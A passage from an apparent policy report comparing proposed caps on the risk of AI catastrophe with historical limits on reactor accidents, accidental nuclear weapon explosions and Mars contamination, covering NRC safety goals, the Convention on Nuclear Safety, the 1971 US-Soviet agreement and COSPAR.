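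The benchmark still affects decisions. If a plant exceeds it and the operator wants to use a risk assessment to justify changing the terms of its licence, the proposed changes should reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. The NRC also uses the benchmark when deciding whether an improvement to an old plant would make enough difference to justify ordering it.

The NRC had less success with a stricter guideline, which would have limited the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity to 1 in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent several years trying to define a large release. They found that any definition, combined with that limit, would be far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and in 1993 they gave up. The NRC was working within one country on a technology it knew well, so two rival governments would probably find it even harder to define a severe loss of control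 of AI.

Companies sometimes proposed stricter figures than the government wanted to impose. Around 1990 the American industry set itself a target for new designs of a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. The commissioners welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement.

A new American licensing rule, in force since 29 April 2026, gives probabilities a larger role. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that risk assessment mostly supplements other requirements under the older rules but becomes central for applicants who choose the new one. These applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, which the NRC must find acceptable. The NRC has said, however, that operators need not continuously demonstrate that they meet the targets. The NRC's draft guide on setting targets (2026) was open for comment until September. The rule still has a fixed limit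 for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), someone at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year.

Britain's approach divides risk into three bands, which the Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Above the upper line, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. Between the lines, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. This is a legal duty, although the numerical limits are guidance. For example, if a plant's nearest neighbour faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the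 cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

An American advisory committee had proposed something similar in 1980, with a lower figure to aim for and a higher one that no reactor should exceed. It also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people, so that a single accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. The 1986 policy included neither idea. Its numerical goals concern the risk to an average neighbour, so a reactor beside a city could meet the same goals as one in a desert, even though an accident near the city could kill many more people. Such a limit would be a poor model for AI, where the main fear is a disaster that affects everyone.

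Britain is reconsidering who should set its limits on nuclear risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) advised the prime minister on how to build reactors faster without compromising safety. Nuclear Engineering International quotes its recommendation that the government, "not individual regulators", should define how much risk the country tolerates. The government has accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle and plans to implement them by the end of 2027. The argument for the change is that accepting a risk is a political choice, which engineers can inform but should not make alone.

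### What 1 in 10,000 means for 440 reactors

About 440 power reactors operate around the world. If each had a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, we would expect 0.044 core-damage accidents a year worldwide, or one every 23 years. The chance of at least one would be about 36% over ten years and 83% over forty. Most people would live through several accidents somewhere in the world, even though the risk would sound remote to the owner of one reactor.

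At 1 in 100,000, the average gap would be about 227 years. If the number of reactors then grew tenfold, the gap would shrink back to 23 years, even though every plant still met the stricter figure. So anyone who uses reactor figures for AI, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has, needs to say whether the limit covers one system, one country or the world. If twenty AI projects each carried an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, their combined annual risk would be about 1 in 500.

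Most accidents that damage a reactor's core would not cause a catastrophe. The accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of the core but released little radioactivity, because the containment building held. Nothing obvious would contain a severe loss of control of AI in the same way, so limiting its risk to 1 in 10,000 per year would protect people much less than the same limit on core damage does.

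### Whether anyone should believe the numbers

The first full risk assessment of American power reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to its summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely as a falling meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a single accident.

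Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and it thought the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

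The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 implied a chance of only about 2.5% that a core melt would have occurred by that date. The accident counts against the estimate but does not refute it. The study had also correctly identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

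Risk studies of individual plants also gave reasons for doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share an owner and a basic design. The first calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, and later ones put it at twice as likely. Under a risk cap, a revision of that size could decide whether a country had broken the agreement. The group also pointed to a backup shutdown system that had proved much less reliable in use than the risk studies indicated.

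The worldwide record is only a rough test of the numbers. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents with severe core damage, and there have been three that everyone counts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. (The total is higher if the three Fukushima reactors are counted separately, or if partial melts at small early plants are included.) When the expected number is two, three or more occur about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with 1 in 10,000. It is hard to reconcile with an average of 1 in 100,000, which would produce three or more accidents in only about one in 900 such histories.

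That average covers old and new reactors, and estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than for those now running. To be 95% confident from experience that the rate is below 1 accident per 100,000 reactor-years, regulators would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take 440 reactors nearly 700 years. Until then they have to rely on the calculation, while allowing for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, as Ord and colleagues recommend.

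The NRC's advisers accepted much of this. In 1987 they warned of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but thought regulators would still make more consistent decisions with the calculations than without them. That seems right for the use they had in mind. A regulator choosing which pump to replace only needs to know which failure contributes most to the risk, so an error that affects every figure equally doesn't matter. But a risk cap depends on the total, which is the least reliable figure in the assessment.

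### The wave at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan seemed to have a generous margin against tsunamis. In 2002 its owner, TEPCO, estimated that the site needed to withstand waves of up to 5.7 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea. The ratio of about 1.75 was slightly larger than the 1.6 in the 1946 ignition report, but the 5.7-metre estimate rested on a judgment about which past earthquakes could happen again, and where, rather than on deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

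In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake off the coast of Fukushima could send a wave up to 15.7 metres high onto the site. Experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake was plausible there. Managers asked for more research and put off building defences.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a wave about 14 or 15 metres high flooded the site. Only one diesel generator across the plant's six reactors kept supplying power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

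Calculating the risk of failures inside the plant more carefully would not have saved it. Suppose an analyst in 2008 had estimated the chance of a wave above 10 metres at 1 in 1,000 per year, and had assumed that such a wave would disable the grid connection, the diesels and the switchgear together. The core-damage frequency would then have been close to 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the American benchmark, however reliable each pump was. Risk studies in Japan had concentrated on failures that begin inside a plant. The safety margin and the calculated probabilities both depended on the same estimate of the tsunami hazard.

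The accident also exposed a gap in what the American goals measure. It forced more than 160,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed nobody in the days and weeks that followed, so an accident like it could add almost nothing to the risk of early death that the NRC limits. The NRC's staff raised the question of contaminated land in 1997 and 2000, before the accident, and again in 2012. In 2013 the commissioners decided only to update the guidance on costs and benefits, and said that economic damage should not have the same regulatory standing as public health.

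### A treaty built on reports

Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe and gave governments a reason to agree on safety. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its drafters wanted the countries that run reactors to take part, so the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had started up, before it could take effect. The IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015) records that it took effect in October 1996.

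The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must assess its plants before and during operation, plan for emergencies, and consult neighbouring countries that a new plant might affect. It must also take "appropriate steps" to ensure that designs provide defence in depth. If a party can't bring an old plant up to standard, it should shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date. The convention sets no limit on the probability of an accident and no penalty for breaking its rules.

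The convention relies on peer review instead. According to Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026), each country must report every three years on how it is meeting its obligations. Other countries read the report and send written questions, which the government answers when it presents the report at a meeting in Vienna, where the debate is confidential. No inspector checks the plants on the convention's behalf, so a government could hide a weakness by leaving it out of its report. Peer review can still influence a government that wants to look competent, especially if its own regulator can use foreign criticism to demand improvements.

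The meeting in April 2026 showed how much this process depends on goodwill. The convention has 87 parties, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from ASNR, the French regulator. Russia's report covered the Zaporizhzhia plant, which its forces had seized from Ukraine, as if it were Russian. Britain replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention* (2026) that only Ukraine may report on the plant, and that any other report risks undermining the whole process. In the EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the European Union's nuclear community and dozens of states also condemned the claim, but the convention gave them no power to send inspectors or impose penalties.

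### Switzerland's amendment

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to make the convention more demanding. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment that would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happened, at "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would have applied to existing plants, so that suitable improvements could be identified and carried out.

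The proposal set no numerical cap on risk, and a country could have complied while its reactors still had some chance of contaminating the surrounding land. But it would have made a general duty more specific, and the part about existing plants could have been expensive. Filters on the vents of a containment building, for example, trap much of the radioactivity if operators have to release steam. In 2013, the NRC declined to order them immediately at American plants of the Fukushima type, although its staff had recommended doing so.

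In spring 2014, a two-thirds majority voted to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. By then, countries agreed that safety should improve but not on how much international action this required, according to elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. A European diplomat said that the opponents saw it as "a matter of national sovereignty". Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* cited diplomats who named Russia and the United States as opponents. The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reported that the opponents also argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments.

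The worry about parliaments was partly justified. An amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the parties (58 of 77 in 2015) had ratified it, and it would bind only the parties that ratified. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, warned against a "two tiered, two speed" system. However, delay is a better reason to start early than not to start, and an amendment that bound 58 countries would have left the others no worse off.

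The parties also agreed to decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the amendment. On 9 February 2015, the conference concluded that it could not reach consensus on the Swiss text and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under the declaration, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), new plants "are to be" designed and built in line with an objective close to the Swiss one. Countries are to assess the safety of existing plants regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The principles are meant to guide governments "as appropriate" and are not legally binding.

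Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI, he called the result a success for the world and for Switzerland. Both statements can be true, because the other countries endorsed Switzerland's aim but did not agree to be bound by it. The declaration did add one practical duty, emphasised by the German Environment Ministry, which is that governments must now report on how their national rules reflect its principles.

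### How far an arms race explains the refusal

In 2015, two leading nuclear powers refused a binding objective much looser than a numerical cap, even though no country needed to run its reactors less safely to beat a rival. So even if the AI race ended, governments might still refuse to bind themselves, because they objected to the cost of changing systems already in use or to foreigners having a say in domestic rules.

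But the refusal is not good evidence that these governments wanted to run large risks. Grossi told the conference that nearly all the parties with nuclear plants had reassessed them after Fukushima or committed to do so. The United States already used a core-damage benchmark at home that was more specific than anything in the Swiss text. It seems to have accepted limits more readily when its own officials did the calculations, chose the exceptions and could change the figure later. Nobody in Vienna proposed a numerical limit, so it is unknown how governments would have responded to one.

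The European Union shows that states can go further. In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, its members adopted a binding directive that set a similar objective for new reactors and required timely and reasonably practicable improvements to old ones. They already had a common court that could rule on breaches, and several had decided to give up nuclear power, which made strict rules less of a burden for them. The directive still sets no maximum probability for an accident. The European example is also more encouraging for a group of allies than for rivals such as the United States and China, which share no such court.

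Reactors also differ from AI in who suffers from an accident. The worst damage usually falls on the country that runs the plant, which gives its government a strong reason to be careful even without a treaty. Neighbours have less influence over the risk they face. Singapore's ambassador argued at the 2015 conference that accidents can cross borders, so safety also concerns states without reactors (Foo, 2015, *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee*). States in the same position with AI would have even more reason to want a limit, since a severe loss of control might harm them as badly as the country responsible. They would also have little to offer that country in return for accepting a limit.

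The AI boom may now be adding to pressure to loosen reactor rules as well. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'* describes the NRC's July 2026 proposal to drop a long-standing principle for limiting radiation doses. The proposal came during President Trump's campaign to quadruple American nuclear generation, partly to meet AI's demand for electricity. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, denied that it would lower safety standards. The principle mainly governs routine doses rather than accidents, so dropping it would not necessarily make a meltdown more likely.

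## Nuclear weapons accidents and the 1971 US-Soviet agreement

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use. Neither wanted one to explode by accident, which could have killed many of the owner's own citizens or looked like the start of an attack. Both governments accepted the risk because safer weapons would have been slower to use or more likely to fail in a war. In 1968 American officials set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental explosion in their own arsenal, but the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents contained no such limits.

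### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the engineer Weaver explains why it is hard to design for both. A switch that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators makes an accidental explosion less likely, but if the switch sticks in a war, the weapon won't explode when it is used.

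Suppose a switch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing by mistake in a crash and a 1-in-200 chance of failing to close when the crew arms the weapon. With two independent switches, the chance that both close by mistake in a crash is 1 in a million, and about 1% of weapons are duds. Each additional switch makes an accident a thousand times less likely but leaves the commander with about five more duds per thousand weapons, so with three switches the chance of an accident is 1 in a billion and about 1.5% of weapons are duds.

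The Army objected when engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, asked for an extra switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. A commander could count any duds the switch caused in a test, but couldn't see the accidental explosions it prevented. Pride also played some part. Sandia's engineers called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers answered that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a Sandia history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained.

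Early bombs mostly avoided the problem because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until shortly before use. In 1957 a bomb fell through the closed doors of a B-36 in New Mexico and blew a crater 25 feet wide. There was no nuclear explosion because the capsule was not inside the bomb.

In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside weapons, which made the weapons quicker to use. After that, switches and other safety devices were the main protection against a nuclear explosion in a crash. A 1959 Sandia study, included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), concluded that safety had become "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

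### Bombers in the air

The Strategic Air Command, which operated America's long-range bombers, feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground, so it began keeping some in the air with nuclear bombs aboard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), regular flights began in 1958, and the main phase, Operation Chrome Dome, lasted from 1961 to 1968. Crews flew 24-hour missions, refuelling in the air, with up to 12 armed B-52s flying at once.

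Each bomber typically carried either four hydrogen bombs or two larger ones (Kristensen 2004, *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*). So even if an attack destroyed every American airfield, up to 48 bombs would still be on their way to Soviet targets. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the command flew as many as 75 of these missions a day. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote about them with respect.

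Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, thought that both countries should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, since neither would then gain by attacking first. If he was right, the flights lowered the chance of a deliberate war while raising the chance of an accident. A limit only on the risk of accidents would not take the lower chance of deliberate war into account.

This could lead a careful government to accept a high risk of an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm from one accidental nuclear explosion is 1 and the harm from a nuclear war is 1,000. If the flights lower the yearly chance of war by 1 in 2,000, they prevent an expected harm of 0.5 a year. A government that thinks an accident could never start a war would then accept up to a 50% yearly chance of an accident. If an accident has a 1% chance of starting a war, its expected harm rises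 from 1 to 11, and the government should accept at most about a 4.5% yearly chance.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, six days after the Strategic Air Command received permission to announce the flights, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. As the aircraft came apart, forces on one bomb pulled out pins that were supposed to stay in place until the crew released it. Its parachute opened, and it went through most of the arming sequence on the way down. An arming switch in its "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion.

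The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started. Hitting the ground turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. McNamara later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, pointed out that three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to protect it. The fourth, a switch, worked as designed, but he noted that other bombs had flown with the same kind of switch already armed because of shorted wires or human error. If each of four mechanisms had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, all four would fail together once in 100 million accidents. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up defeated three of them at once, which on the same figures would leave a 1-in-100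 chance of disaster. The Fukushima tsunami similarly defeated backup systems together.

On 17 January 1966, a US B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, on the coast of Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four nuclear bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. The Americans removed 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took 80 days to recover it.

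The last of these crashes happened on 21 January 1968 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Someone had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source in the bomber, and they caught fire. Six of the seven crew members bailed out and survived. The bomber hit the sea ice, and its four bombs broke apart, spreading plutonium. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Kristensen writes that the United States believed a 1951 defence agreement permitted the armed flights but had not told the Danish government about them.

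In all three accidents, other countries or local people bore part of a risk they had not agreed to. The Spanish villagers and the Greenlanders gained at best a small share of whatever safety the flights provided.

### What ended the flights

The day after the Thule crash, the Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off the aircraft, and it never resumed the armed flights. The timing suggests that the accident ended them, but the command wrote in its own history that the crashes at Palomares and Thule "alone were insufficient to end it" (Strategic Air Command, 1991). It also cited the cost of the flights, the demand for bombers in the Vietnam War, and missiles that had made the flights less necessary. The command had an interest in playing down its accidents, but other evidence supports its account. By April 1964 it had as many intercontinental missiles on alert as bombers on ground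 alert. It had also cut the airborne bombers from 12 to four by the time of the Palomares accident, and the remaining flights continued after that accident.

Missiles in underground silos could survive an attack and respond within minutes, so keeping bombers in the air added much less than before. If the flights in the invented example now lower the yearly chance of war by only 1 in 100,000, they are worth 0.01 a year, and the highest acceptable chance of an accidental explosion drops from 4.5% to about 0.09%. The government can therefore become far more cautious without fearing an accident any more than it did before.

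Most likely, missiles and cost had made the flights easy to give up, and the Thule accident determined when they ended. The political damage probably mattered more than any new estimate of the danger. Denmark was about to hold an election, and the American embassy was worried about the reaction there. It urged Washington to say, falsely, that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule. The Soviet Union did not have to offer anything in return for the end of the flights.

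### The limits of 1968

American officials had discussed acceptable odds of an accidental explosion since the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks* describes an early report under which expected deaths from accidental nuclear explosions were to be no higher than yearly American deaths from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. Weaver reports that a study based on the frequency of such disasters recommended limits of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. The limit for atomic bombs allows about an 8% chance of an accidental explosion over ten years.

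By the late 1960s, agencies were using different units. A limit of 1 in a million might apply to one weapon or to all of them, and to one year or to a weapon's whole life. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, 1 in a million per weapon per year comes to about 1 in 100 per year overall.

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the units for accepted risk in letters he wrote in 1968. A panel of scientists reproduced the letters in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

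| Situation | Highest allowed probability of a nuclear explosion | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the arming signal | 1 in 1 billion | Per warhead, over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, before the arming signal | 1 in 1 million | Per warhead, for each exposure or accident |
| The high explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million that the nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | Per detonation of this kind |

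The last row is the one-point safety rule. For a full nuclear explosion, the conventional explosive around the plutonium must squeeze it evenly. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set the explosive off at one point, which squeezes the plutonium unevenly. Walske required the nuclear design itself to meet the limit, without a separate safety device.

These limits cap probability, and they define the outcome precisely, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed to do for a "large release" from a reactor. But they don't limit how often accidents happen. If a bomber crashes with four warheads that each just meet the standard, the chance of a nuclear explosion is about 4 in a million. An air force that doubled its flights and had twice as many crashes would double the yearly risk without exceeding any of the three limits. There was also no numerical limit on scattering plutonium, the harm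 that occurred at Palomares and Thule.

### How far the weapons met the limits

Sandia's engineers soon found that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met the new standards. When they burned and crushed components in tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. So they designed a system whose behaviour in an accident would be easier to predict.

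The new system encloses the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electricity. Arming signals can enter only through two "strong links", switches that respond to specific signals unlikely to occur in an accident. Engineers were confident that each would fail to protect the weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, so two independent ones would meet the limit of 1 in a million. The system also has a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. In a fire, the weak link should therefore disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

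The first weapons with this system entered the arsenal in 1977. In 1990 a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that 52% of American nuclear weapons had it. The rest did not meet the government's own standards, which Walske had set 22 years earlier. Only 25% of the arsenal had insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to detonate in a crash and scatter plutonium.

The panel was especially concerned about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on runways. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire or collision on the runway might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon took the missile off alert bombers only in June 1990, after the *Washington Post* publicised the problem. The military had therefore kept weapons of doubtful safety next to aircraft fuel even after it ended the airborne alert flights.

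Officials traded safety for military performance in the W88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so it makes a warhead heavier. In 1983 officials could have adopted it by giving up one of the missile's eight warheads, perhaps 10% of its range, or a modest amount of explosive power, but they kept the conventional explosive. They also judged the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places. The panel replied that the data for a credible analysis did not yet exist. As with governments in an AI race, it is hard to tell whether these officials tolerated a risk or did not believe in it.

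Experiments could not show that a weapon met the limits, even if it had every modern feature. The panel said that odds of 1 in a million or 1 in a billion were "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" for every possible accident. Recent three-dimensional computer models had also shown that accidental nuclear explosions were more likely in some warheads than scientists had believed. The limits were still useful because they gave engineers a reason to require two strong links instead of one.

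The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded later in the 1990s that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War had made those weapons less valuable, so the government gave up less by retiring them.

### Do organisations understate the risk?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear accidents and near-accidents to test two theories. The more hopeful theory is that an organisation can handle dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, provide backups and learn from mistakes. The other, which Sagan found more convincing, is that accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. He added that military organisations have goals besides safety and that people who fear blame hide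 mistakes, so their leaders underestimate the risk.

One of Sagan's examples is the bomber that crashed near Thule. Its task was to watch the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet strike. If the bomber had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would have fallen silent together, as they would have in an attack, and commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet strike.

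Much in the declassified records supports Sagan's view. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion from a weapon with proper safety controls "approaches zero". The Goldsboro crash happened less than three years later. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification. The Sandia history describes the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions", and reports that some officials became angry when engineers showed them burned circuit boards. Also in the 1970s, senior officials reasoned that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident.

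The history comes from William Stevens, who led much of Sandia's safety work and had long-running disputes with some of these officials, so his account is not neutral. It also contains examples that support the hopeful theory. When one official at the Atomic Energy Commission objected that a crew member could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris submarine missile, the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. The Sandia engineers who found the flaws were also part of the weapons programme.

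The best evidence against Sagan is that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. The physicist Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called this record "perfect" in reply to a question from Congress in 1990. But we can learn little from it about small probabilities. Air Force aircraft had 25 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and January 1968. If each had a 1-in-50 chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 60% chance that none of them did. Many of those accidents involved older bombs without their nuclear capsules, so the record of sealed weapons in crashes is even shorter.

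If a risk cap required a country to report its own probability of an accident, organisations like these would produce the figure. The Drell panel proposed giving independent "red teams" direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy if they disagreed with a weapon's designers. It also wanted the designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than have critics prove that it was not. Both changes would help a government that wanted an honest estimate, but a rival would still have to take the result on trust.

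### The agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington on 30 September 1971. It took effect the same day and has no end date. In the first article, each side undertakes to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, so each government alone decides how much risk to accept.

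The American record shows how little the first article required. In 1990, nearly half of the country's nuclear weapons failed safety standards that American officials had set before the agreement. This did not breach the agreement, because the government could say that it had improved its safeguards as fast as it thought necessary. The agreement did not mention Walske's limits or set any others, and it gave neither side a right to inspect the other's weapons. It also did not prohibit either side from flying armed bombers.

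The duty to notify is more demanding. Each side must tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the direction of the other. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the two sides are to use the hotline between their capitals for urgent messages. These duties are more specific than anything the United States and China have published about their AI incident channel.

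However, the notification rule does not require a country to disclose how much risk it is accepting. An accident like Goldsboro might not have required a message to Moscow, since two unexploded bombs in a North Carolina field were unlikely to start a war. Even if the United States had sent a message, it would not have had to mention that a single switch had prevented the explosion. Jones's memo about the switch remained secret until 2013.

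The agreement could still have made accidents much less dangerous. In the earlier example, an accidental explosion had an expected harm of 11, of which 10 came from a 1% chance that it would start a war. If a prompt message lowers that chance to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 2, even though the accident itself is no less likely. The agreement might also lead a government to accept more accidents, as an AI incident channel could, but the extra risk would have to be large to cancel the gain. Nobody knows how believable such a message would have been after an accidental nuclear explosion, because neither side ever had to send one.

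Each side also had a reason to want the other's weapons to be safer. A Soviet accident might have started a war that destroyed the United States, and an extra safety switch on a Soviet warhead would not have helped the Soviet Union win a war. Weaver describes studies in the mid-1990s that favoured informal exchanges of ideas about weapon safety among the five recognised nuclear powers, but warned that a rival with safer designs might be able to keep its weapons more ready for use.

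A numerical limit would have been much harder to agree on. To check it, each side would have needed to examine the inside of the other's warheads, which were among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. Even then, no test could have confirmed odds of 1 in a million, which was the problem the Drell panel had faced.

The two governments built on the part of the agreement they could check, which was the duty to give notice of missile launches. Each side's warning systems can detect the other's launches, so it can easily tell when a notice is missing. In 1987 the governments agreed to send these notices through new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, under a protocol published by the United Nations. In 1988 they signed a further agreement on announcing missile launches, which reaffirmed their 1971 obligations (Russian Life, 2009).

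## A shared probability limit in the space race: contamination of Mars

In May 1964, seven years before the US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, scientists from both countries met in Florence and helped set numerical limits on the risk of accidentally contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) adopted the limits, and later in the decade it capped the total risk from every country's missions. Few other cases come as close to a risk cap between rivals. But COSPAR belonged to an international council of scientific unions, so it could only make recommendations to governments.

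### The fear of spoiling Mars

In the 1950s nobody knew whether there was life on Mars, and a spacecraft carrying microbes from Earth could have made the question impossible to answer. Lawrence Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* explains that the microbes might spread across the planet and hide or destroy any native life, or that a probe's instruments might detect microbes that had travelled with it. Hall, NASA's first planetary quarantine officer, also worried about samples that might bring alien organisms back to Earth, but COSPAR's limits concerned outbound spacecraft.

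NASA first tried to allow no risk. In October 1959 it ordered its engineers to sterilise any payload that might hit the Moon or a planet. Taken literally, this meant killing every microbe inside the components as well as on their surfaces, because a crash could break the components open. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), Army biologists had found living microbes inside new capacitors and transformers.

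The Ranger probes to the Moon showed how hard the order was to follow. Engineers heated the parts to 125°C for 24 hours because more heat often ruined electronics and less left some organisms alive. The project's manager ranked reliability first among 16 competing requirements and sterilisation 14th. After three sterilised Rangers failed in 1962, critics blamed the heat, and NASA told the laboratory that built the probes to stop sterilising them with heat.

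Scientists had good reason to think microbes could not grow on the Moon, so dropping the heat treatment was defensible. But President Kennedy had also promised to land a man there by the end of the decade, and astronauts carry microbes. The strict rule was therefore relaxed in the part of the space race where the two governments competed hardest.

### From zero risk to a shared budget

For planetary missions, NASA replaced the goal of absolute sterility with a probability. At a conference in July 1962, the engineer L. D. Jaffe estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to about 1 in 10,000. The participants adopted this figure as their goal for planetary flights. The goal was therefore originally based on what engineers could achieve, not on how much risk to Mars was tolerable.

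Jaffe used the same figure to work out a looser limit for Venus. If a microbe released there had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding somewhere to grow, a mission could run a 1-in-10 chance of releasing one and still keep the risk of contamination to 1 in 10,000.

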